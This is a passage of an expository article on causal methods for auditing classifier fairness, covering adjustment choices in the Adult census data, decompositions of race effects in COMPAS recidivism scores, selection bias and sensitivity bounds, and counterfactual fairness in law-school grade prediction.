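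Rahmattalabi and Xiang point out that if we treat gender as determined at conception, nearly every measurable variable is "post-treatment", and conditioning on such variables can give misleading estimates of discrimination. In the Adult data, these variables include education, occupation, hours and marital status. Age and country of birth are better candidates for adjustment, but neither differs enough between men and women to explain much of a 20-point gap. Unless selection into the data distorts the comparison, the total effect of sex on a classifier's predictions should therefore be close to the observed gap, as at Berkeley.

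If an analyst adjusts for every other input, on the principle that more controls are safer, the adjustment formula reduces to the average effect of an input flip. This happens because A and the other inputs together determine the classifier's prediction.

Berarducci and colleagues show how much a single column can change the estimated effect. They built FairMind, a program that computes causal effects from tabular data, and ran it on a revised version of the Adult data. With education as the confounder and weekly hours as the mediator, women's chance of a low income was about 19 points higher than men's, and about 16 of those points were a direct effect. They then replaced education with relationship and native country as confounders, with hours and occupation as mediators. The total effect fell to 0.5 points out of a gap of 17.4. Confounding by relationship accounted for practically all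 the rest in FairMind's analysis, and the researchers concluded that there was no substantial discrimination.

That conclusion depends on relationship coming before sex in the causal order, or at least not after it. But being a husband doesn't determine a person's sex, so the column is better treated as a mediator. The formula also needs the incomes of female husbands, which creates a positivity problem. FairMind smooths its estimates by adding an imaginary record to every cell for each possible outcome, so an empty cell gets a 50% chance of a high income. A little under half of the husbands in the Adult data have high incomes, so smoothing gives female husbands about the same chance of a high income as male ones, which probably helps to push the effect towards zero. The observed gap fell from 19 points to 17 between the two analyses, which suggests that smoothing matters here, because the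 choice of confounders should not change that gap.

Modellers disagree about the causal structure of the Adult dataset. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025) uses equations in which sex affects education and working hours but not marital status. *Causal Humility* (2026) ran three common procedures for inferring causal graphs on the data and found that the same explanation of unfairness could appear under one, be absent under another and remain unresolved under the third.

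Rahmattalabi and Xiang suggest making the question more tractable by imagining a change in how one decision-maker perceives a person's sex at a stated moment, rather than a change in the person's sex itself. When an employer reads a résumé, the applicant's education is already settled, so the analyst may adjust for it. Interview scores come later, and adjusting for them could hide discrimination. If the interviewers marked women down and the firm then hired by score, men and women with equal scores would have equal chances of being hired. Choosing a later moment makes more columns safe to adjust for and hidden confounding less likely, but the analysis then can't detect earlier discrimination. The effect of perceived sex at a given moment differs from the total effect of sex, and is often more useful when a court wants to know what a particular employer did.

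### The average effect and the effect within one group

*Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Khademi, Lee and colleagues, 2019) defines two fairness criteria. A decision is "fair on average causal effect" (FACE) if E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = 0 over the population. It is "fair on average causal effect on the treated" (FACT) if the same average is zero among members of one group, such as women.

The two measures can differ when the effect varies between people. In the age example, the effect is 0.10 at every age, so both equal 0.10. If the effect were 0.20 for the young and zero for the old, the population average would still be 0.10, but the average would be 0.12 among people with A = 1, 60% of whom are young, and 0.08 among those with A = 0.

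To estimate the population effect, Khademi and colleagues weight people by inverse probabilities and then fit a regression that includes the other columns. (Their weights are "stabilised", that is, multiplied by the overall share of the person's group. In the age example this turns 1.67 and 2.5 into 0.83 and 1.25.) For the effect within a group they use matching: each woman gets a man with a similar propensity score, whose income stands in for what she would have earned as a man. They applied both methods to the Adult data and to records of New York police stops from 2014:

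| | Whole population (FACE) | Within the group (FACT) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women's odds of a high income, relative to men's | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Black-Hispanic men's odds of arrest after a stop, relative to White men's | 1.31 | 1.17, not significant |

An odds ratio of 0.34 means that someone with a 32% chance of a high income as a man would have about a 14% chance as a woman. With 0.56, it would be about 21%.

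For the police stops, FACE indicates racial bias and FACT doesn't. Khademi and colleagues suggest this is because the measures average over different people, but chance could also explain it. The FACT estimates have wide margins of error and vary with the matching method. One method gave an odds ratio of about 1.38, which is higher than the population figure but also not statistically significant. Even for the Adult data, the 95% interval around 0.34 is roughly 0.17 to 0.70, which includes 0.56.

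A more serious problem is that Khademi and colleagues adjusted for 45 features in their Adult analysis, everything except sex. Rahmattalabi and Xiang criticise the analysis for not separating variables that come before the attribute from those that come after. Khademi and colleagues concede in a footnote that their estimates probably represent direct effects, not total ones. Adjusting for so many features also makes positivity harder to satisfy. They found no pairs of men and women with identical values on every feature. Looser methods did find matches, but nearest-neighbour matching used only 4,922 men as matches for 13,330 women.

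These are also effects on Y, the recorded income or arrest, not on a classifier's prediction. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) assesses the data and the classifier separately in its analysis of Adult, which uses non-causal criteria. It assesses the data by fitting an outcome model and correcting for that model's errors with held-out records. For the classifier, it compares the groups' average scores without this correction, because even an inaccurate score is the classifier's actual output.

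### Scoring classifiers by their total effect

Islam and colleagues did measure effects on predictions. They tested 13 methods for making classifiers fairer, in 18 variants, on three datasets: Adult, German credit records, and COMPAS, which covers American criminal defendants. They used an ordinary logistic regression as the baseline. One of their five fairness scores was the total effect of the protected attribute on the prediction, which they computed with DoWhy, an open-source library for causal inference.

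Four of the variants use causal reasoning, and all of them alter the training data. Two change the recorded outcomes to remove either the attribute's direct effect or its effect along chosen paths. The other two insert and delete records until the outcome depends on the attribute only through columns that the user has declared admissible. These variants reduced the total effect on every dataset. Most of the other methods aim for equal rates of positive predictions or equal error rates. They changed the total effect unpredictably and often made it worse, particularly the direct part.

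As the teacher-firing example showed, a classifier can have equal rates and still have a large total effect. Even without confounding, a classifier can equalise the rates by favouring women directly by enough to offset what they lose through hours and occupation. The total effect is then zero, but only because a new direct effect cancels the indirect one. The causal methods also took much longer to run than the simpler ways of altering the data.

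On the Adult data, Islam and colleagues found that most of the effect of sex was indirect, through columns such as education, occupation and hours. Mahajan (2025), in *CausalFairnessInAction*, reports nearly the opposite for a logistic regression on the same dataset. Of a 20.3-point gap in predictions, 16.5 points were direct, 3.9 were indirect and none were spurious. The choice of columns may explain the difference. Mahajan's mediators were education and occupation, and a classifier with few other inputs is likely to rely more on the sex field, which can act as a proxy for the missing columns. The split between direct and indirect effects therefore depends heavily on which columns the classifier receives. The total effect is less sensitive to this choice, because influence lost from one path tends to shift to another.

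### What the software automates

Current software does nearly all the remaining work once the user has assigned each column a role. The user gives FairMind the data and specifies the target column, the protected attribute, the confounders and the mediators. FairMind then estimates the probabilities, computes the total, direct, indirect and spurious effects, and divides the indirect effect among the mediators. The target is normally the recorded outcome, but the same formulas apply to a column of predictions.

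A language model then writes up the results, using only the computed numbers. Berarducci and colleagues justify this choice with a test on the records of 395 students, in which a language model that worked directly from the raw data got the total effect wrong and misjudged the mediator's contribution. It also used 15,150 tokens (the word fragments that such models process), while the combined system used 5,673.

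Plečko and Bareinboim provide an R package, faircause, for the same standard fairness model. Mahajan's library estimates some of the probabilities with Gaussian mixtures, which is faster than computing them directly. *FairPFN* (2025) estimates the effect of race in the Adult data with DoWhy, which fits a model to each equation of a causal graph and can then simulate the interventions. This method doesn't require choosing an adjustment set, but every equation on the path must be roughly correct.

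None of these tools determines whether the relationship variable is a confounder or a mediator. Mahajan says the library doesn't solve the choice of graph, and Berarducci and colleagues list distinguishing mediators from confounders as future work. A user who misclassifies relationship will get a fluent report that sex has almost no effect on income.

### Race, age and other attributes with many values

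The comparisons so far have involved two values of A. When A has more values, each pair has its own effect, and averaging the effects can hide large differences between them. Berarducci and colleagues computed the total effect of race on income for six pairs of categories in the Adult data. The effects ranged from −0.126 to 0.095, but their unweighted average was 0.006. An unweighted average also gives a pair of very small groups as much weight as the comparison between White and Black Americans. When the values have an order, as levels of education do, the total effect of going from the lowest to the highest is the sum of the effects of the individual steps, so an analyst can see where on the scale the change happens.

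Comparing every pair of ages is impractical because fifty ages form 1,225 pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of ages. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, replace the pairs with derivatives, which measure how fast the prediction changes as age increases slightly. Suppose a classifier's score is 0.002 × age + 0.005 × weekly hours, and weekly hours equal 30 + 0.2 × age. One more year of age adds 0.002 to the score directly. It also adds 0.2 weekly hours. By the chain rule, the derivative along a path is the product of the derivatives along its arrows, so the path through hours adds 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001, and the total effect is 0.003 a year.

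For a path that the law or the user forbids, Edström and colleagues require the derivative to be zero at every age, because the average could be zero even for a score that rises until age 50 and falls afterwards. For a permitted path, they require each permitted input to influence the prediction exactly as much as it influences the real outcome. This second condition matters because a model that is not allowed to use age can shift age's influence onto other inputs. In one of their simulations, forcing a model to ignore the protected attribute cut its coefficients on two correlated inputs from about 1, the correct value, to about 0.5.

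The two requirements are not always compatible. Suppose an employer's model may use experience but not age. If a year of experience raises pay by the same amount at every age, the model can copy that amount and ignore age. But if experience raises pay more for younger workers, a model that ignores age can't reproduce the effect of experience at every age. Edström and colleagues prove that, for direct effects like these, a predictor can meet both requirements only if the permitted input's effect on the outcome doesn't depend on the protected attribute. That is, ∂²E[Y]/∂a∂w must be zero, where a is the protected attribute, w is the permitted input, and the expectation is conditional on all the direct causes of Y.

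When it isn't zero, their method lets the user choose how much weight to give each requirement. They tested this on the COMPAS data, with age, race and sex as protected attributes and prior offences and the severity of the charge as permitted inputs. All the constrained models predicted reoffending less well than the unconstrained one. The version that weighted both requirements heavily preserved the influence of the permitted inputs much better than the alternatives, but it kept slightly more direct influence from the protected attributes.

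## Recidivism scores: hidden causes, selected data and uncertain graphs

The estimates so far depend on three assumptions: that no hidden factor influences both the attribute and the classifier's inputs, that the records are a representative sample, and that the causal graph is correct. All three are hard to defend for criminal records, because police decide whose offences are recorded.

The best-known case is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool from Northpointe (now Equivant) that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica published two years of follow-up data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* recounts that COMPAS had overestimated the risk of 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 23% of the White ones.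 Among those who did reoffend, it had underestimated the risk of 48% of the White defendants and 28% of the Black ones. These error rates don't show whether race caused the differences, or through which causal paths.

### The graph and the nine-point gap

Plečko and Bareinboim fit the Broward data into the standard fairness model. The protected attribute A is race, coded 1 for non-White and 0 for White. Age and sex are the confounders. The mediators are the number of juvenile offences, the number of prior offences and the degree of the current charge. Race is associated with age and sex in these data, but nothing in the records explains why, so a dashed arc joins race to the confounders. *COMPAS Analysis*, a worked example on Plečko's website, points out that the arrow from race to prior offences allows for the possibility of biased policing.

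Plečko and Bareinboim start from a gap of 9 percentage points between non-White and White defendants. This is probably a gap in recorded reoffending, although they describe it as a gap in who gets classified as high-risk. *COMPAS Analysis* names recidivism as the outcome in the same graph, and the gap in the scores themselves is much larger, with African-American defendants 25 percentage points more likely than all others to score above 5.

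In this graph, the indirect part of the gap runs through the record and the charge, and the spurious part arises because the groups differ in age and sex. To measure the direct and indirect parts, Plečko and Bareinboim compute each effect twice, once changing race before the mediators and once after, and average the results. For the lender's original model, this average would give a direct effect of 20 points and an indirect effect of 10.

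*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) estimates one of the two components of the spurious part. White defendants' observed rate is 2.6 points lower than the rate would be if everyone were set to White. Age accounts for 2.2 of those points, presumably because White defendants are older on average, and sex accounts for 0.4. The paper describes its outcome in the same ambiguous way, so the 2.6 points probably also refer to reoffending. The other component is the corresponding difference for non-White defendants. If age and sex each have the same effect on the outcome in both groups, the whole spurious part equals 2.6 points divided by the non-White share of defendants. With a share of two thirds, that is 3.9 points, which would leave about 5 of the 9 points as the total effect of race on recorded reoffending.

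Most of those 5 points probably come from the indirect effect. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) examines models trained on the same data to predict reoffending, and removes one kind of effect at a time. Removing the indirect effect lowered the AUROC, which measures how reliably a model ranks reoffenders above other people, by about 12%. Removing the spurious effect lowered it by 6%, and removing the direct effect hardly changed it. Removing a large direct effect would probably have reduced accuracy more, although these reductions don't measure each effect's share of the gap.

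Other results concern Northpointe's own predictions:

- Plecko and Bareinboim found that race has a smaller indirect effect on the prediction than on actual reoffending. Turning the predicted probability into a yes-or-no decision at 50% then widened both the indirect and the spurious differences.
- *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) found no significant difference between the spurious effect on Northpointe's prediction and the spurious effect on reoffending (p = 0.30).

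So on these measures the score mostly inherits differences already present in the arrest records, and the cut-off adds to them.

Equalising the groups' rates does not remove the direct, indirect and spurious effects. Plečko and Bareinboim trained three classifiers on the COMPAS data with standard methods for closing the observed gap. All three classifiers reduced the gap substantially, but the effects remained and partly offset one another. Plečko and Bareinboim also prove that if the coefficients of a linear causal model are drawn at random, the most accurate linear predictor with no observed gap will almost never have all three effects equal to zero.

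### A hidden common cause

Unlike the lender's auditor, outsiders can't run COMPAS on inputs of their choice. According to *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022), Northpointe's predictions do not use race, and the original model had more features than the Broward data contain. If an auditor finds a direct effect of race on the score, the effect must therefore come from an input missing from the data or from a hidden common cause.

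Suppose an auditor adjusts for age and sex and estimates that being non-White raises the chance of a high-risk flag by 5 percentage points. Suppose also that some unrecorded factor, such as growing up in a heavily policed neighbourhood, is 20 points more common among non-White defendants of the same age and sex, and that it raises the flag rate by 25 points. This factor produces a difference of 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5 points, so race may have no effect. The auditor cannot tell from the data whether this is the case or whether race has a 5-point effect and no such factor exists.

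The 5 points are an error in the estimate of the total effect only if race did not cause the factor. If a family's race influenced where it could live, the neighbourhood is a mediator and the 5 points belong in the total effect. They would still be an error in an estimate of the direct effect.

Because the data can't rule out a hidden factor, analysts ask how strong it would have to be to explain away the estimate. This is called sensitivity analysis. When the factor raises the flag rate by the same amount in both groups, the answer is a matter of division:

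| How much more common the factor is in one group | Rise in flag rate needed to explain an effect of 0.05 | Rise needed to explain an effect of 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 50 points | 100 points |
| 20 points | 25 points | 50 points |
| 40 points | 12.5 points | 25 points |

A hidden factor that is only slightly more common in one group therefore can't fully explain an effect of 0.10, since no factor can raise a rate by more than 100 points. For factors that differ more between the groups, the analyst has to judge whether they are plausible, and can use a measured variable for comparison. By the rough calculation above, age accounts for about 3.3 points of the gap in reoffending. A hidden factor with one and a half times the influence of age would explain the remaining 5 points. That doesn't seem far-fetched, given how little the data include about defendants' lives.

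An analyst can also add the hidden factor to the model and estimate the effect again. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, simulated 10,000 loan applicants and, in one version, made approval depend directly on gender. Changing gender only along forbidden paths changed the prediction for 43% of applicants. They then added a hidden yes-or-no factor at several strengths and refitted their equations each time. At the strongest setting, the lower end of the 95% interval for this share was about 21%, far above their 5% compliance limit. The finding of discrimination therefore holds for hidden factors up to that strength, but not necessarily for stronger ones.

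### Who gets into the data

Selection can create a difference between groups even without a hidden common cause. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups commit an offence, and police arrest half of the offenders in both. They also arrest 10% of non-offenders in the first group and 5% in the second.

| Out of every 1,000 people | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offenders | 200 | 200 |
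| Offenders whom police arrest | 100 | 100 |
| Non-offenders whom police arrest | 80 | 40 |
| Total arrests | 180 | 140 |
| Offenders as a share of those arrested | 56% | 71% |

An analyst who has only the arrest records sees a 16-point difference in offending between groups that offend equally. The first group appears to offend less because police arrest more of its innocent members. Arrest depends on both group and offending, so looking only at arrested people creates an association between the two. More arrest records would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

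The same policing can also distort the outcome, in the opposite direction. The COMPAS data count someone as having reoffended if police arrest them for another crime within two years. Both groups offend equally, but with the arrest rates above, the heavily policed group would look 4 points worse, with 18% rearrested compared with 14% of the other group. The two errors have opposite signs but different sizes, so an analyst can't rely on them to cancel out.

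Selection also changes what the total effect means. Some non-White defendants in Broward County might never have been arrested if they had been White, and would then have no COMPAS score. An effect estimated only among defendants therefore leaves out race's influence on who becomes a defendant.

If the analyst knew the arrest rates, the first error would be easy to correct. Write the offending rate as odds, the number of offenders per non-offender. Then:

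odds in the population = odds among those arrested × (arrest rate of non-offenders / arrest rate of offenders)

The first group has 100 arrested offenders to 80 arrested non-offenders, so the odds are 1.25. Multiplying by 0.10/0.50 gives 0.25, or one offender to four non-offenders, which is the correct rate of 20%. In the second group the odds are 2.5, and multiplying by 0.05/0.50 gives 0.25 again.

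In practice nobody knows how often police arrest innocent people. Suppose the analyst is confident only that the rate is between 5% and 10% in each group. The offending rate could then be between 11% and 20% in the first group and between 20% and 33% in the second, so the difference between the groups could be anywhere from 0 to 22 percentage points. This range is less precise than the single estimate of 16 points, but it includes the true difference, which that estimate got wrong.

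### How fragile fairness measures are

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automated this kind of calculation for three defects in data. The first is the use of a proxy outcome, such as arrest in place of offending. The second is selection. The third is an organisation's own policy affecting the outcome. For example, a bank that charges some borrowers higher interest makes them more likely to default, so they look like worse risks in its records.

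They first checked 14 standard fairness datasets from areas such as credit, criminal justice and university admissions. Stand-in outcomes appeared in 69% of the datasets, and selection and outcome-changing policies each appeared in 85%. Every dataset had at least one of these defects, and 61% had all three.

To use their method, an analyst:

1. draws a causal graph that includes the defect;
2. sets a limit on its strength, such as the largest share of outcomes that could be wrong;
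3. adds any other assumptions that seem safe.

A program then searches all the causal models that fit the data and these limits, and finds the lowest and highest values the fairness measure could take. Stopping the program early gives bounds that are still valid but wider than necessary. The method uses only the attribute, the recorded outcome and the prediction, so an outsider could apply it to a tool like COMPAS without knowing the tool's inputs.

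Fawkes and colleagues applied the method to common fairness measures for three types of classifier. Realistic defects often made the bounds so wide that the measure was uninformative. Demographic parity, which requires the observed gap in predictions to be zero, was the most robust measure. Predictive parity, which requires the same share of flagged people in each group to go on to reoffend, was the most fragile. In general, measures that depended more heavily on the outcome were more fragile.

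That pattern arises because the gap in predictions doesn't involve Y, so errors in Y can't change it once the classifier is trained. Such errors can distort the total effect on Y, but not the total effect on Ŷ. A classifier trained on inaccurate outcomes may make worse predictions, but the auditor still measures their dependence on race correctly. Selection can distort either total effect, and measuring either one requires a causal graph, which demographic parity does not.

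### Bounds on the effect of race, age and sex

Bounds can also replace the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. The classifier in the earlier example flags 48% of people with A = 1 and 32% of people with A = 0, with equal numbers in each group. Without any causal assumptions, nobody knows how many of the people with A = 0 it would have flagged under A = 1. It could be anywhere from none to all of them, so E[Ŷ | do(A = 1)] lies between 0.24 and 0.74. By the same reasoning, E[Ŷ | do(A = 0)] lies between 0.16 and 0.66. The total effect could therefore be anything from −0.42 to 0.58.

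Bounds of this kind always have a width of 1 and include zero, so on their own they can't establish the direction of an effect. Further assumptions can narrow them. For instance, if having A = 1 never makes anyone less likely to be flagged, the effect lies between 0 and 0.58. Working out the range that the data and assumptions allow is called partial identification.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* applies this idea to COMPAS, with a score above 5 as the outcome. All its figures therefore concern the prediction, not reoffending. Race is African-American or other, age is over or under 30, and the number of prior offences is above 2 or not. The method has four steps:

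1. An algorithm called Fast Causal Inference looks for causal graphs that fit the statistical dependences in the data, allowing for hidden common causes.
2. The researchers discard graphs that contradict background knowledge, for example that a criminal record cannot change someone's age.
3. For each remaining graph, a program repeatedly draws a set of equations and a distribution of hidden factors that could have produced the data. It needs only a limited number of hidden states to cover every possibility. With four yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes, 17 states are enough.
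4. The program computes the effect in each draw and reports the range containing the middle 95%.

In a test on 50,000 simulated records with known effects, the ranges contained the right answer for the direct, indirect and spurious effects. For the COMPAS data, the program used 4,000 draws per effect. The table gives the results in percentage points, with signs arranged so that the three parts add up to the observed gap:

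| Comparison | Observed gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| African-American v. other | 25 | 0 | 0 | 23 to 28 |
| Over 30 v. under 30 | −20 | −45 to −3 | −11 to −4 | −26 to 32 |
| Male v. female | 6 | 0 | −2 to 17 | −13 to 15 |

The range for race is only 4 points wide because the graph from the first two steps has no causal path from race to the score. It has only hidden common causes that link race, charge, prior offences and score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero, so the spurious effect must equal the whole observed gap, and the 4-point width is mostly sampling error.

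The ranges for age, 42 points wide for the direct effect and 58 for the spurious effect, are more typical of what the method can do when a graph leaves several paths open. The researchers conclude that being older directly lowers the score. This matches the table, which uses defendants over 30 as the reference group. But their estimate of the direct effect averaged over all defendants ranges from about 0 to +10 points. Nearly all of that range has the opposite sign, so I would not treat the direction of the effect as settled.

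The zero direct effect of sex may not be good for women either. The paper cites earlier research finding that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. If so, a score that ignores sex would overstate women's risk.

When the data can't distinguish between two sets of equations, the 95% range also depends on how the program generates its draws, because that determines the share each set receives. A range that has to cover every possible model would run from the lowest draw to the highest, and would be even wider.

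### When only part of the graph is known

The result for race depends on a graph that an algorithm partly inferred from data. Causal discovery algorithms like this one test which variables are independent of one another, sometimes after holding others fixed, and keep the graphs that would produce the pattern they find. They can't always determine which way an arrow points. For example, if race affects prior offences and prior offences affect the score, with no other connection, then race and the score are independent among people with the same number of priors. The same is true if both arrows are reversed.

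*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with the season, a lawn sprinkler, rain and a slippery pavement. In one graph the rain makes the pavement slippery, and in another the slippery pavement causes the rain. Both graphs imply the same independences, so the data do not rule out the second, although common sense does.

Discovery therefore usually ends with a partially directed graph, in which some connections are arrows and others are lines with no known direction. Background knowledge can turn more lines into arrows. In *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) show how to measure a classifier's fairness with such a graph. They add the prediction as an extra variable with an arrow from every other variable, since the classifier may use any of them. They prove that the enlarged graph is still a valid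 partially directed graph, so existing results about computing causal effects apply to it.

Whether the total effect of A can be computed depends on the lines attached to A itself. If a line connects A to a variable M that the classifier uses, M might be a mediator or a confounder. The two cases generally give different answers, so the effect can't be computed. If every connection to A has a direction, the effect can be computed even when lines remain elsewhere, because the analyst knows what to adjust for without knowing whether, say, one mediator influences another.

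An organisation that wants a classifier with no such effect can avoid the problem by using only variables that A certainly does not influence. Zuo and colleagues note that this makes the classifier considerably less accurate. They prefer to let it use the other variables too and penalise it during training in proportion to the remaining effect, which is possible only when that effect can be computed.

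The method assumes no hidden common causes and no selection bias, and neither assumption is realistic for COMPAS. Race is associated with age in these data, so under these assumptions one must influence the other. An arrow from age to race makes no literal sense, but it leads the analyst to adjust for age, which is also correct if the two share an unrecorded cause. Adjusting for prior offences doesn't similarly solve the problem of a hidden cause they share with race, because prior offences may also mediate race's effect on the prediction.

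### When plausible graphs disagree

The two COMPAS graphs differ on this point. Plečko and Bareinboim draw an arrow from race to prior offences, so any difference in scores that arises through criminal records is an effect of race. The total effect is then whatever remains of the 25-point gap in high scores after adjusting for age and sex, which could be most of it. In the graph from the 2025 study, hidden common causes explain the association between race and prior offences, so the total effect of race on the score is zero.

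The first graph seems more credible to me. The second implies that race has no influence on anyone's arrest record in Broward County. The algorithm produced that graph from data that reduce a criminal history to two yes-or-no variables. Evidence about policing, such as whether officers arrest Black and White people at different rates for the same conduct, would be a better basis for choosing between the graphs.

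Kareem and Çeliktaş tested the effect of wrong arrows in their simulated credit data, where the correct graph gave a harm rate of 43%. When they left out the direct arrow from gender to the outcome, the rate fell to 1.2% and the audit no longer showed discrimination. When they added an extra arrow, the rate rose only to 44.5%. A reversed arrow is more dangerous than an extra one because it can turn a mediator into a confounder. This happened with the relationship column in the census data, and the estimated effect of sex on income almost vanished.

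An analyst who can't decide between graphs can estimate the effect under each and report every result. The method in the 2025 study instead pools its draws from all the graphs, although its COMPAS analysis had only one graph left for each attribute. Pooling can mislead because, if one graph implies an effect of zero and another an effect of 0.20, the pooled average is 0.10, which neither graph supports. Separate estimates would show that the difference comes from one arrow and help identify evidence that might settle whether that arrow belongs in the graph.

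An institution might also pick whichever graph makes it look best. Kareem and Çeliktaş propose requiring it to publish its graph, and say which paths it considers acceptable, before it starts using the classifier. In their study, two experts proposed arrows independently. The experts' agreement was 0.81 on which arrows exist and 0.74 on which are acceptable, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They settled the remaining disagreements by consulting regulators' guidance and Plečko and Bareinboim's work.

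## Predicting law-school grades: when the average hides individual effects

Even if experts agreed on every arrow in a causal graph, they could not use it to work out what would have happened to one particular person. An average effect doesn't require that knowledge, but Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, argue that fairness is about individuals. By their definition, a predictor is counterfactually fair if each person's prediction would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Formally, for every person with A = a and other recorded attributes X = x, and for every other value a′ and prediction y:

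P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

The main example is predicting first-year grades at law school. The data come from a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, and include each student's race, sex, earlier grades (GPA) and entrance exam (LSAT) score. A school could use such predictions to choose applicants, although the survey covers only students who had already been admitted.

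### A model with a hidden ability

Kusner and colleagues assume that race and sex influence all three academic measures through social factors. They add an unobserved ability K, which they call knowledge, and assume that it is independent of race and sex. With A standing for race and sex together and Y for the first-year grade, the model is:

- K is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1
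- GPA = b₁ + w₁K + v₁A + noise
- log of the expected LSAT score = b₂ + w₂K + v₂A
- Y = w₃K + v₃A + noise

They fit these equations to the data, infer each student's knowledge and predict the grade from that alone.

A second model does not use the ability variable. It splits the GPA and the LSAT score each into a part explained by race and sex and a remainder specific to the student, then predicts the grade from the two remainders. This requires the stronger assumption that each remainder would be exactly the same whatever the student's race or sex.

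### The three steps of an individual counterfactual

The second model is easy to work through by hand. Suppose that the LSAT score is X = 30 + 5A + U, where A is race, coded 0 or 1, and U is the remainder. An applicant with A = 0 scores 34. To find the score this applicant would have had under A = 1:

1. Infer the unobserved factors. Here U = 34 − 30 = 4.
2. Change the attribute to A = 1.
3. Recompute everything downstream. The score becomes 30 + 5 + 4 = 39, and the predictor runs on the new score.

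A population average needs only the last two steps, while the first makes the answer specific to this applicant. In the ability model, the first step produces a range of likely values for K rather than a single number, because a good score may reflect knowledge or luck.

A model that ignores race and predicts a grade of 0.05X is not counterfactually fair, because changing the applicant's race raises the prediction from 1.70 to 1.95. A model that predicts 0.05U, which is 0.05(X − 30 − 5A), gives 0.20 either way. It needs race as an input to subtract race's contribution to the score.

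An input flip leads to the opposite conclusion about both models. It shows no effect in the model that ignores race, but in the counterfactually fair model, changing A to 1 while keeping the score at 34 lowers the prediction by 0.25.

The fair model also gives different predictions to applicants with the same score. Among applicants who score 39, those with A = 1 have a remainder of 4 and those with A = 0 have a remainder of 9, so the A = 0 group gets higher predictions. People who accept the model will see this as credit for overcoming a disadvantage, but skeptics will see it as unequal treatment of equal results.

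### What fairness costs in accuracy

Kusner and colleagues trained four predictors on 80% of the students and tested them on the rest. The table shows each predictor's root mean squared error, a measure of how far its predictions typically are from the actual grades.

| Predictor | What it uses | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Race, sex, LSAT, GPA | 0.873 |
| Attribute-blind | LSAT, GPA | 0.894 |
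| Fair, with remainders | The parts of LSAT and GPA that race and sex don't explain | 0.918 |
| Fair, with ability | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors' errors are 5% and 6% larger than the full model's. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if race and sex affect first-year grades, because a fair predictor has to leave that influence out.

To check the two unfair predictors, Kusner and colleagues used their fitted ability model to generate students with actual and with changed attributes. Changing race shifted the predictions of both, though less for the attribute-blind one. Changing sex made little difference, because sex has only a weak effect on the scores in the fitted model. This check assumes the ability model is correct, so it can't test that assumption. Kusner and colleagues defend the check by saying that researchers in causal inference commonly test a method on data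 that satisfy its assumptions.

### Why a zero average effect is too weak

A weaker standard would require only that the average effect be zero. Kusner and colleagues reject it because a predictor could meet it while discriminating strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half.

Suppose that a classifier accepts or rejects 100 people as follows:

| | Accepted if A = 0 | Rejected if A = 0 |
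| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted if A = 1 | 30 | 20 |
| Rejected if A = 1 | 20 | 30 |

Changing everyone from A = 0 to A = 1 raises the prediction for 20 people, lowers it for 20 and does not change it for 60. The classifier accepts 50 people under each value of A, so the average effect is 0. But the flip rate, the share of people whose predicted class changes, is 40%.

Effects may rarely cancel so neatly in practice. In the Berkeley admissions model, for example, nobody did worse as a man, so the flip rate and the total effect were both 14%. But Kusner and colleagues argue that saying nothing cancels out is itself a claim about individual counterfactuals. That claim requires the assumptions that the average was supposed to avoid.

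### The price of the stronger standard

Those assumptions are demanding. An auditor who has estimated both averages knows the totals of the table above, 50 accepted under each value of A, but not the four numbers inside it. The flip rate could be anywhere from 0%, if the same 50 people are accepted both times, to 100%, if no one is accepted both times. In general, if the classifier accepts a share p₁ under A = 1 and p₀ under A = 0, the flip rate lies between |p₁ − p₀| and the smaller of p₁ + p₀ and 2 − p₁ − p₀. For Berkeley's 59% and 45%, the range is 14% to 96%.

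More data would not help, and neither would an experiment. Let U be a fair coin that lands 0 or 1, and let the classifier accept anyone whose input M is 1. Compare two equations for M:

- M = U, whatever A is.
- M = U if A = 0, and M = 1 − U if A = 1.

Under both equations, half the population is accepted for either value of A. If A could be assigned at random, a trial would give identical results for both. Yet changing A affects nobody under the first equation and everybody under the second. Loftus and colleagues point out more generally that the average effect depends only on the distribution of predictions under each value of A, while individual effects depend on how each person's predictions under the two values are related.

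Measured confounders can narrow the range. *What's the Harm?* (2022) develops this approach for the share of people whom a treatment harms. Suppose half the population is young, and the classifier accepts 90% of the young and 10% of the old under either value of A. Then the prediction can change with A for at most 20% of people in each age group, so accounting for age lowers the overall limit from 100% to 20%. *PC-Fairness* (2019) compares bounds on individual effects with a tolerance, so the verdict can be fair, unfair or undecidable from the data.

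Flipping the attribute in the input avoids this difficulty, because the auditor sees both predictions for every record. Calculating the total effect requires assuming the causal equations. Kusner and colleagues concede that these equations are generally impossible to refute, even with experimental data on every variable, and recommend treating them as provisional conjectures.

### Absolute effects and whole distributions

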